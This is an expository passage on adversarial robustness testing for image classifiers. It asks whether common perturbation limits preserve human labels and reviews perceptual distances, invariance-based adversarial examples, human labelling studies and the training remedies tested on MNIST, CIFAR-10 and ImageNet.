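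The photograph limits were also loose by current standards. An L2 size of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard's 0.5, and 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might be impossible to fool at lower limits. Their study is therefore good evidence that the size of a change doesn't determine its effect on the label, but it is little evidence on whether 8/255 is too loose for CIFAR-10. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks within 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people would see, for example from a house to a road. The researchers were judging their own images, without a panel of raters, so their observation is little more than a reason to check.

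### The smallest change that alters the label

Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation of an image x with label y as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \text{no class}\}\}$$

The smallest change that would alter the label people assign, ε*, differs from image to image. A goldfinch that fills the frame takes a very large change to become a pineapple, but one that occupies a 14 × 14 patch takes an L2 change of around 12, if the repainted values move by about 0.5 each. If two photographs have ε* of 12 and 60, a limit of 20 is too loose for the first, because it includes images that people would label differently. It is too strict for the second if it excludes larger changes that would keep the label. Lowering the limit to 10 ensures that the first photograph keeps its label, but it makes the test on the second even less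 demanding.

If the limit is strict, a model can pass the test and still fail on large changes that people would ignore. Borji notes that nobody has established whether robustness to small perturbations extends to large ones that keep the label.

The definition leaves out images in which people see no class, so a limit below ε*(x) can still allow unreadable images. With an L∞ limit of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

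Nobody can compute ε*(x) exactly, since it would require asking people about every possible change. But the size of any change that makes people give the image a new label is an upper bound on ε*(x). If a search finds no such change, the search may just have been poor.

Even if a tester knew ε*(x) and set a separate limit for every image, the limit could exclude images that keep the label. In some directions, these may lie much further away than the nearest image with a different label. Sharif and colleagues give two examples, small photographs of a dog and a horse that have been slightly rotated and shifted. They look almost the same, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values have changed, and the L2 size of the change is at least 15.8, more than thirty times the leaderboard limit. A model that is robust up to ε*(x) may still fail on the rotated dog. If the tester raises the limit enough to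 include it, the limit also includes images that are no longer dogs, and a model must call those images dogs to pass.

### Why an exact distance is as hard as the task itself

A better distance would put the rotated dog close to the original and the pineapple far from the goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for any image x with label y, any image x₁ with the same label and any image x₂ with a different one,

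$$\text{dist}(x, x_1) < \text{dist}(x, x_2)$$

Every 3, in any handwriting, must be closer to a given 3 than any 5 is. Constructing a distance measure that meets this condition is provably as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

The proof works in both directions. Suppose somebody has an aligned distance. They store one labelled example of each class, which for digits means ten images. To classify a new image that people would read as a 3, they measure its distance to all ten. The stored 3 is the closest, because the definition puts every 3 closer to it than any image that isn't a 3. The nearest example therefore always has the right label, so this nearest-neighbour rule is a perfect classifier. Now suppose somebody has a perfect classifier. They set the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and to 1 otherwise, and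 this distance is aligned.

Anyone who had an exact distance could therefore build a model that makes no errors, and would have little need for a robustness test. The second half of the proof also shows that alignment has little to do with how visible a change is, since a neat 3 and a 3 with a thick grey line through it are at distance 0.

The lemma rules out an easy way to get a perfect distance, but an approximate one can still be useful, just as an imperfect classifier can. Alignment requires the right order for every set of three images, whereas a limit only has to keep out nearly all label-changing images around ordinary test inputs while letting in a good range of harmless changes. A crude distance can do this if ε is small, and a better one might do it at a larger ε.

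### How often people notice a change

Most research on better distance measures tests whether people notice a change, not whether they would relabel the image. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Each person saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and used the arrow keys to increase a change step by step until it was just noticeable. Each photograph had ten kinds of change, including two standard attacks.

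If a norm matched what people notice, all just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have about the same size in that norm, but their sizes differed. In the cat photograph, for example, the median L∞ size of a just-noticeable change was 35 (out of 255) for a small rectangle and 12 for a larger one.

Two changes that each move 288 values by the same amount have equal size in every pixel norm, even if people notice one more easily than the other. When the 288 values were scattered over the cat, people needed a median change of 62 per value before they noticed it, compared with 37 when the values lay around the cat's eyes. No formula that ignores where the changes are can account for this difference. Of the measures Sen and colleagues compared, the L3 norm, which adds up cubes instead of squares, fitted best, though still loosely. Three photographs are a small sample, but they are enough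 to refute a rule that is meant to hold for all images.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) supports the same conclusion. Twenty people picked the images they judged closest to a source image. Their choices agreed with one another's but not with the ranking by L1, the sum of the absolute changes.

More recent studies, which tested people in different ways, give very different answers on how visible changes of up to 8/255 are. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed people two ImageNet pictures one after the other, for one second each, and asked whether they were the same. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed 330 people examples of altered bird photographs, then had them judge single photographs of birds. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot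 Personalization* (2025) used pairs of original and altered photographs of people. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) asked people to mark single images as altered or clean.

| Study | Noticed at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 11% | 39% | not tested |
| *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* | over half | over 80% | not tested |
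| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | not tested | 27% | 42% |

The tasks, pictures and attacks all differ, so the rows don't contradict one another. In the first study, people also called 4.1% of identical pairs different. But a limit of 8/255 doesn't by itself guarantee that a change is invisible. The last of these papers also compared four attacks at the same limit of 16/255. Ten people were each shown 40 images and asked to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack but only about 30% of the images from each of two others. All 40 images were altered and people had to pick exactly half, so these figures rank the attacks but don't show how often people would notice the changes unprompted.

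None of the four studies asked participants what the picture showed. A picture of a bird with visible noise usually still shows the same bird, so high detection rates count against claims that the changes are invisible but not, by themselves, against the standard test.

### Structural similarity and moving brightness

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images in small windows, by average brightness μ, contrast σ, and how far the values rise and fall together, σ with both subscripts:

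$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xx'}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_3}$$

The constants C keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero, and identical images score 1. The measure relies on the assumption that people care more about local patterns than exact pixel values. Sharif and colleagues found that it can give similar images low scores and different images high ones. The slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36 against its original. Photographs of two different animals scored 0.89, while one of them scored 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself, so any threshold that accepts the noisy copy also accepts the photograph of the other animal.

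The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one image into another by moving brightness between pixels. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) introduced it as a limit for attacks. Using this limit assumes that moving brightness a short way matters little to people, which suits small shifts and rotations. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found that the distance grows roughly in line with the strength of common real-world changes, while L2 distance does not.

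But moving a little ink a short way across the open top of a 4 can turn it into a 9. Sen and colleagues also rejected this distance as a measure of what people notice, though the version they tested compares images as one-dimensional histograms and may miss the benefit of measuring how far brightness moves across a picture.

The limit also creates a computational problem, because an attack has to bring the image back within it after each step. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that the earlier approximate method left images well inside the limit. An attack that uses only part of the allowed change makes the model look more robust than it is.

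### Distances taken from neural networks

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what two images do inside a trained network. The network turns each image into successive layers of numbers. LPIPS rescales these so that no layer dominates through its size, joins them into one long list φ(x), and takes the L2 distance between the lists. Laidlaw and colleagues used this as an attack limit:

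$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

One of the two attacks steps towards a wrong answer and then returns to the allowed region. The other searches more freely, but subtracts a penalty for any distance beyond the limit ε and raises the penalty tenfold whenever the result still exceeds that limit.

The assumption is that networks trained to recognise objects respond to roughly the features people do, and there is decent evidence for this. Across seven kinds of attack, average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. Training against LPIPS-limited attacks also protected a network against kinds of change not used in its training. On a subset of ImageNet, it kept 32.5% accuracy when five other attacks, including recolouring and warping, were each applied to every image, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on L2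 attacks.

The correlation is between averages for whole attacks, though, and attacks with the same LPIPS limit weren't equally noticeable. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the changes from one of the new attacks and 27% of those from the other. The accuracy figures use the original labels, so they can't show that people would still assign those labels to the changed images.

A network that measures distance can itself be fooled. According to *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), imperceptible changes often reverse such a metric's ranking of which of two images is closer to a third, while people's ranking stays the same. An attack that searches under an LPIPS limit could easily find these weak spots, especially when the network under attack also supplies the distance, as in one variant by Laidlaw and colleagues. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust)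 Perceptual Metrics* (2025) proposes taking the distance from adversarially trained networks. This should help, but the test of one model's robustness then relies on another model being robust.

Several recent papers use these measures only to describe perturbations that a norm already limits. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and does not call any of the changes imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares its attacks with ordinary edits. The attacks at 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing.

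### Limits inside a generative model

A generative model can turn a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image G(z). An attacker can limit the size of the change in the code instead of the change in the pixels, so that the new code z' satisfies ‖z' − z‖ ≤ ε. Laidlaw and colleagues mention two early versions, one that alters features within a generator and one that alters the internal representation of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them.

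A limit on how far a generator's latent code may change can allow a new pose or different lighting, which a small limit on pixel changes would rule out. It relies on nearby codes producing images that people see as alike, but does not guarantee this. One small step in the code may change a dog's fur, while another may turn the dog into a wolf, producing a natural-looking image with a different label. The generator may also fail to reproduce the original photograph, in which case even the unchanged code gives a different image.

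### Limits that vary by image or by region

If ε*(x) varies, an obvious answer is to vary the limit too. Sharif and colleagues suggest this but note that it requires either an automatic way to set each limit or a person to look at each image. Proposals from 2025 mostly vary the limit according to what people can see. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls for limits that adapt to image content and viewing conditions, since busy textures hide changes that would stand out on a smooth surface.

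*IAP* (2025) weights each part of a change by how sensitive human vision is there, so the attack can make larger changes where vision is less sensitive. *DASH* (2025) describes related methods that confine changes to fine detail or penalise visible differences in colour. In *VIP* (2025), attacks under a fixed L∞ limit of 0.2 produced worse-looking images than attacks with no fixed limit, apparently because the changes were visible in flat regions.

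These methods assume that a change people are unlikely to notice is also unlikely to alter the label. This is usually right, but the assumption can fail if the label depends on texture, such as the markings that separate two species of bird. Some training methods instead keep perturbations away from the parts of an image that people rely on to label it.

Another approach is to cap both the total change and the change to any single value, as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does. This would rule out the patch in the earlier example if the cap on single values were below 0.5. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) shows how much the placement of the change matters under joint limits. When the share of the total change placed in the most important tenth of the image rose from about 10% to 24%, the attack's success rate on ImageNet rose from 24% to 43%, though the images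 from the stronger attacks did not look closer to the originals.

Adding a second limit removes some images that a human would label differently from the original, but it can also remove images that keep their label. If neither limit allows a small rotation, the combination won't either.

### A procedure for setting and defending a limit

1. Decide what people must still perceive. If the purpose only needs the label to survive, test for that. A claim of invisibility needs separate evidence.

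2. Choose a distance to suit the changes in question, and state the image size and the scale of the values. L∞ is reasonable for noise. For rotations and shifts, it is simpler to limit the degrees and pixels directly than to look for a norm that treats them as small.

3. Work out the most concentrated change the limit allows. For L2, this is (ε/a)² values changed by a each. Compare that area with the smallest object in the dataset that decides a label, and add a cap on single values if the object would fit inside it.

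4. Look for label changes within the limit. For a sample of images, measure the distance to the nearest image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and have somebody try to change the label by hand. Each success gives an upper bound on ε*(x). If many of these bounds fall below the proposed ε, the limit is too loose.

5. Ask people to label altered images at several limits, with "no class" as a possible answer. Include ordinary attack results as well as images made to change the label. In the L2 study by Sharif and colleagues, the first kind kept its label in 89% of answers and the second in only 57%. To check the failures in one robustness score, a tester needs the first kind, because those are the images that lowered the score. A certificate covers every image within the limit, so its limit has to hold up against the second kind too.

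6. Fix the limit before comparing models, and report scores at a few values on either side of it, with the share of altered images that lost their label at each. If that share is 2% at one limit and 20% at the next, readers can see where the scores stop being reliable.

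## Testing whether the limit is too loose

To test whether a limit ε is too loose, a tester can search within it for an altered image that people label differently from the original. Finding one shows that ε is too loose for that original image, regardless of any model's output. The tester then runs the model on the altered image. If the model assigns it the same label as the original, the altered image is an invariance-based adversarial example, and the standard test would have missed the error.

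### Two pictures with the same scores

Jacobsen and colleagues, who introduced invariance-based examples, put no limit on how much the image could change. A network turns an image into a list of numbers at each layer, and the last list holds a score for each class. Under their definition, an altered image x' is an invariance-based example if people label it differently from x but some chosen layer produces exactly the same numbers for both. The model therefore gives both images the same answer.

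Such pairs are hard to construct for an ordinary network, because its layers discard information along the way. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built an invertible network F, whose output contains everything needed to recover the input. Part of the output, z_s, holds the class scores. The rest, z_n, has no influence on the answer. To make an example, they took z_s from one picture and z̃_n from another and ran the network backwards:

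$$x' = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n)$$

The resulting image had the class scores of the first picture by construction but looked like the second. This worked for almost any pair of images, both on MNIST and on ImageNet, where all 1,000 scores stayed the same. The network had an ImageNet error of 29.5%, close to that of common networks of the time. A gradient search found similar pairs for ResNet-152, a standard network that isn't invertible, although the scores matched only approximately.

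Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the class but not for using the rest of the evidence. To fix this, they trained a second classifier to read the class from z_n, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. Swapping z_n then changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

They also tested the remedy on digits with an added pixel whose position indicated the class. Networks trained on these digits made almost no errors on them. Without the extra pixel, a standard network got 74% of the digits wrong, the invertible network 57%, and the invertible network with the new loss 35%.

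None of this tests a limit, since x' can be any distance from x. Tramèr and colleagues add that without a limit, the attack is trivial if only the model's final answer has to match. Given an 8, an attacker can submit any clean digit that the model misclassifies as an 8. They therefore required x' to lie within ε of x.

### How to search for a changed label

Tramèr and colleagues didn't use the models under test in their search. Human labels are expensive, so they wanted one set of altered digits that would serve for every model. For a test image x, say an 8, the algorithm has four steps:

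1. Collect the training images of every other digit, leaving out the 20% that are least typical.
2. Make variants of each one by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, shearing it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. People should still give these variants their old labels.
3. Choose the variant closest to x in the chosen norm. For the 8, this might be a 3 that lies almost on top of it.
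4. Change x towards that variant, and trim whatever the new label doesn't need.

With the L0 norm, trimming halved the number of changed pixels on average. The 8 and the aligned 3 differ in several patches, and some of these differences are just variations in handwriting. The algorithm keeps the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range, groups them into clusters and tries every combination of clusters, so three clusters give eight candidate images. A generative model trained on digits then scores how plausible each candidate is as an image of its class, so that nobody has to look at them all. The successful images differed from their originals in about 26 pixels.

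With the L∞ norm, the algorithm can move every pixel's value towards the variant's by up to ε. At a limit of 0.3, a black background pixel can rise from 0 to 0.3 and a white stroke can fade from 1 to 0.7. Tramèr and colleagues chose some target digits themselves because they looked more convincing, so a 1 always moved towards a 7 or a 4.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

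### How many labels changed

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered and the rest drawn at random from the altered sets. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the raters chose the same new digit. All the raters gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| Norm and limit | How the digits were altered | Labels changed |
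|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | Algorithm | 55% |
| L∞, 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| L∞, 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| L∞, 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

At the usual limit of 0.3, this simple algorithm could turn about a fifth of randomly chosen test digits into other digits, so the real share must be at least that high. At 0.4, one person with an image editor did far better than the algorithm, which suggests that an automated search alone may badly underestimate how many digits can be changed.

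Some of these figures may not be based on the 70% rule. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that 48 of 100 L0 images and 14 of 100 L∞ images at 0.3 met the rule, but its summary table gives 55% and 21%. The higher figures probably count every image for which a new digit was merely the most common answer, which is how both versions chose images for testing models. Even under the stricter 70% rule, about one digit in seven changed at the L∞ limit of 0.3, which is too many for a limit that is supposed to keep the label.

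### Which models noticed

Tramèr and colleagues next gave the digits whose labels had changed to six models, all of which agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. One had no defence. L0 Sparse was designed to resist changes to a few pixels. ABS, short for analysis by synthesis, classifies a digit by how well a learned generator of each class reproduces it, and Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel black or white. The last two were adversarially trained, one with an L∞ limit of 0.3 and the other with an L2 limit of 2.

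In the table, "standard" is robust accuracy under ordinary attacks, scored against the original labels. "People" is how often the model matched the new human label on digits whose label had changed.

| Model | L0, standard | L0, people | L∞ 0.3, standard | L∞ 0.3, people | L∞ 0.4, standard | L∞ 0.4, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| L0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
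| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Trained with L∞, 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Trained with L2, 2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

The two models with the best standard scores at 0.3 recognised none of the changed digits. The undefended model failed every standard test here, but its labels matched people's more often than any other model's did.

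Some of these comparisons are unfair to the defences because they test a model on changes it wasn't designed to withstand. The samples are also small. If 21 digits changed their label at 0.3, the undefended model's 33% is seven digits and ABS's 14% is three. All six models did better at 0.4 than at 0.3. This is because a smaller change that still alters the human label is less likely to alter the model's answer, so the successes at 0.3 are harder cases.

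The choice of undefended model is a bigger worry. The 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues reports the same L0 scores for the other five models, but its undefended baseline agrees with people on only 54% of the L0 digits, slightly less than ABS and the model trained with L∞. It agrees with people on none of the L∞ digits. The table alone therefore can't show that defences make a model insensitive to label changes.

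A more controlled experiment by Tramèr and colleagues supports the claim better. They trained the same network repeatedly, with L∞ limits from 0 to 0.4, and its agreement with people on changed digits fell as the training limit rose. The harm extended to changes too large for the training to protect against. A network trained at 0.2 had a standard robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet it was worse than an undefended network at noticing label changes of that size. Even training limits below 0.1 reduced this agreement, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by choosing a small limit.

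### A correct proof about the wrong label

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a model for MNIST with a certificate proving that, for at least 87% of test digits, no L∞ change of up to 0.4 could move the model away from the correct original label. Tramèr and colleagues ran this model on all 100 of their automatically altered images at 0.4, including those that people still read as before. It gave the original label for 96% of the images and agreed with what people now saw on 63% (60% in their paper's introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

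The proof is valid, and the model kept answering with the original digit, as guaranteed. People changed their label for 37% of the automatically generated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that never changed its answer would agree with them on the remaining 63% and 12%. Guessing among ten digits would produce agreement close to 12%, but this model consistently gave the original digit, which was wrong for most of the handmade images.

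### Why ordinary test digits don't reveal the problem

A model can classify 99% of ordinary digits correctly and still miss the difference between a 3 and a 5 that differ in a few strokes. Thresholding is the simplest way this can happen. Suppose a model sets every pixel below 0.5 to black and every other pixel to white before classifying the image. Ordinary MNIST digits lose almost nothing, since most of their pixels are already close to 0 or 1. An attacker with a limit of 0.4 can raise a black pixel only to 0.4, and thresholding turns it black again. This makes the model very robust, but it can also erase the differences people use to tell digits apart. The 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues shows a pair of images that people read as different digits but that become identical after thresholding.

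Tramèr and colleagues describe the general problem with a small mathematical model. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let an input have d + 2 features:

$$x_1 = \tfrac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability } \tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1k\right) \\ -z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac{z}{\sqrt d},\, k\right)$$

People look only at the first feature, so O(x) is the sign of x₁. Since x₁ is always ½ or −½, a change of less than ½ can't alter the label.

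In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ has the same sign as z only 50.5% of the time, which makes it nearly useless. But people who assemble datasets centre the digits and drop unusual ones, and the model represents this by reducing k to 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches z about 95% of the time. In the model, a small share δ of the recorded labels are also wrong, so a classifier can't score perfectly by relying on x₁ alone.

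The most accurate classifier trained on the tidy data agrees with people on at least a fraction 1 − δ of ordinary inputs. It uses every feature, giving each of the d weak ones a little weight. An attacker can reverse its answer by shifting all the weak features by an amount proportional to 1/√d, even though x₁ barely changes. Each shift has a small effect, but the effects add up. When d is large, this perturbation is tiny, so the classifier is oversensitive.

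The other classifier looks only at x₂. Since x₂ is always +1 or −1, a change of 0.99 can't alter its sign, so the classifier fails only on inputs it already mislabels. Its robust accuracy at that limit is at least 1 − α/2, or 95% in the example. But the same limit lets an attacker move x₁ from ½ to below zero, which changes the human label. Under the worst permitted change, this classifier never agrees with people, yet it would score as excellent on the standard test at 0.99 and the first classifier would score as worthless.

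MNIST seems to contain features like x₂. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of bright pixels, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in this dataset and survives L∞ changes of 0.4, though nobody would define an 8 that way. Because they built such a feature into their model, the model shows only that the feature can produce a high robustness score. The certified model provides better evidence about real digits. It kept its old answers on test digits it had never seen, so it must have learned something stable that differs from what people use to recognize digits.

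A possible remedy, based on the same model, is for developers to vary x₂ to x_{d+2} at random in the training data, so that a classifier has to rely on x₁. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this on MNIST by training against an attacker that first rotated and shifted each digit and then added noise. This made high standard robust accuracy harder to reach at large limits, as expected if some changes within those limits really do alter the label. The resulting models agreed with people more often than models trained without the rotations and shifts, but those trained at large limits still agreed with people less often than an undefended model did.

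A search for label changes also shouldn't replace the standard test, because each misses failures that the other finds. The 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues shows this with points on two spheres, one inside the other, in 500 dimensions. The classifier must identify which sphere a point is on, and it is almost always right on ordinary points even though it ignores 10 of the coordinates. In this setup, the search for label changes finds errors only from the inner sphere, where an attacker can move a point to the outer sphere by changing only the ignored coordinates, so the true label changes but the classifier's output doesn't. The standard attack finds errors only from the outer sphere, where an attacker can shrink the coordinates the classifier uses and enlarge the ignored ones, which keeps the point on the outer sphere but changes the output.

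### Does any of this apply to photographs?

One objection is that all the human evidence in this study concerns MNIST, whose usual L∞ limit is almost ten times the one for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues reply that they used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations. They predict the same trade-off on other datasets once such models exist. Their photographs, such as the goldfinch that becomes a pineapple, show that very different changes can have the same size under a norm, but they don't show that a model fails at a commonly used limit.

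Some defences for CIFAR-10 aim at robustness up to 32/255, a size at which other researchers had already blended one class into another. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) judge that pictures altered by 8/255 look the same as the originals, that some altered by 16/255 begin to look like something else, such as a frog that partly resembles a deer, and that many altered by 32/255 have lost their label. They base this on example pictures, not a human study. In their examples, low-contrast pictures lose their label at smaller limits than high-contrast ones.

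They also found that attacks computed on an ordinary network look like noise, even when they are large, whereas those computed on a robust network tend to look like the target class. A tester is therefore most likely to find changed labels when measuring a model that is already quite robust, which fits the argument that the problem grows as defences improve.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, worked with ImageNet photographs. They start from one picture, say a goose, and move it step by step towards another, say a Scottish terrier, while keeping the model's answer at "goose". If Δ is the remaining difference between the two pictures and g is the gradient of the model's loss, the main part of each step is

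$$\eta\left(\Delta - \frac{g\cdot\Delta}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

where η sets the step size. The subtraction removes the part of the movement that would affect the model's confidence, at least for small steps, and a small correction makes up for any loss. They ran this on about 1,000 photographs with five targets each. The final pictures looked almost exactly like the targets, and the models still gave the original class with high confidence. Adversarially trained networks failed in this way too, although traces of the goose sometimes remained visible.

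This shows that the failure isn't confined to digits, but it gives little evidence about whether a limit is too loose. Turning a goose into a terrier takes a change far beyond 4/255, the limit used to train the robust networks. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the final picture differed from the target photograph by only about 12/255 at its most altered pixel, on average, so it is an ordinary sensitivity-based example if the terrier photograph is taken as the starting point.

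The same study gives mixed evidence on whether robust training makes models less sensitive to real differences. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence in the original class across blends of the starting picture and two final pictures. For ResNet-50, average confidence was 0.56 with ordinary training and 0.83 with adversarial training, which fits Tramèr's argument. For a transformer, a different type of network, average confidence was lower with adversarial training, at 0.59 compared with 0.68.

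Outside images, *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) studies the same failure in models of networks of linked items, under the name "over-robustness".

There is a strong case that the commonly used limit of 0.3 is too loose for MNIST, and a very strong case that 0.4 is. There is also good reason to distrust limits of 16/255 and above for the photographs in CIFAR-10, but these studies don't show that 8/255 is too loose.

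### Training on digits whose label has changed

If a model ignores changes that matter, a developer could add altered digits to the training data with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried this with 500 digits made by Tramèr's algorithm. Ten people labelled each digit, and the most common answer became its label. For testing, the researchers used 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand.

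| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attacks at 0.3 | Digits altered to change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then label-changing digits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of altered digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adding the label-changing digits after adversarial training undid much of that training. Training on both kinds of example together worked better, but the resulting model was worse than adversarial training alone at resisting ordinary attacks and worse than ordinary training alone at recognising changed digits. Rauter and colleagues calculate that combined training is the best choice if between 43% and 90% of the attacks a model faces are label-changing, but few developers would know that share.

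The most useful finding is that an ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% when it was trained on the same 500 digits with labels supplied by the algorithm instead of by people. The algorithm changes the human label of only some digits, so any rule that labels them all automatically will often be wrong. The experiment used one small network and one dataset, and its scores varied a good deal during training. At one earlier point, joint training had reached 87% on ordinary attacks and 76% on changed digits.

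Addepalli and colleagues tried to avoid collecting human labels for photographs. They first measured the effect of ignoring the problem. In standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, raising the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81% to 65%. They attribute this drop to training pictures that have begun to look like another class but still carry the old label. That is plausible, but larger perturbations are also harder to learn from.

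Their method stops requiring the original label when perturbations are large. On some training steps, the target is a mixture of the network's predictions for the unaltered image and for a strongly altered one. On others, the attack is penalized for LPIPS distance to preserve the image's appearance. At 16/255, under attacks that tend not to change the label a human would assign, robust accuracy was 29.6%, compared with 27.2% for the best earlier method, with about the same accuracy on unaltered images. The gain is modest, and the method substitutes the network's predictions for human labels, which is risky if the network and people interpret images differently.

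### Large changes that models ignore

In the July 2026 study, Borji turned photographs into coloured noise with an attack that sets a minimum size for the change instead of a maximum. Each step makes the model more confident in the original class, and if the image gets too close to the original, the attack moves it further away.

The five people in the pilot could choose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes or "cannot tell".

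| L2 size of the change | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People gave the original label | 85% | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People answered "cannot tell" | 7% | 6% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |

At the largest sizes, most people could not name anything they saw, so these images differ from Tramèr's, in which a 3 becomes a readable 5. At sizes 5 and 8, about a quarter of the answers (only five at each size) named another class, but people also named a wrong class for 8% of the unaltered pictures.

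Adversarial training didn't help against this attack. The prediction of a network with 45% standard robust accuracy stayed the same as reliably as that of an undefended network, and Borji found practically no correlation between robustness to small changes and resistance to the attack. But the attack succeeded almost every time on nearly every model, so there was hardly any variation to correlate. The result also doesn't contradict Tramèr's finding that robust training makes models more vulnerable, because an attack with no upper limit succeeds so often on undefended models that a robust model can hardly do worse.

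Borji's images are also tailored to a single network. On a subset of ImageNet, a second network gave the original label to only 10% of the images made for the first, and to almost none at larger sizes. A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of clean pictures caught every CIFAR-10 image made for the main network. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it completely and still succeed almost as often.

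The pilot's results for small changes are the most relevant to choosing a limit. People did as well on pictures with changes of size 1 and 2.5 as on unaltered pictures, and the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. But this attack is designed to keep the model's answer, not to change what people see, so it is a weak test of whether 0.5 is safe.

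## Running a human study of altered images

Borji's pilot had only five raters and was too small to show that small changes are safe. To defend a limit on such changes or an attack, a tester needs more raters and images. The tester also has to settle most of the details before collecting answers, including the question, the choice of images and the rule for combining several answers into one label.

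### Three questions that test different claims

Suppose a tester shows somebody an altered photograph of a dog. The tester can ask what the photograph shows, whether anyone has modified it, or whether "dog" is an acceptable label for it. (Altered text needs other questions, such as whether two sentences mean the same.)

Only the first question yields a human label, so only its answers can check the assumption behind the standard test. The second tests whether people notice the change, which matters to an attacker who must avoid suspicion.

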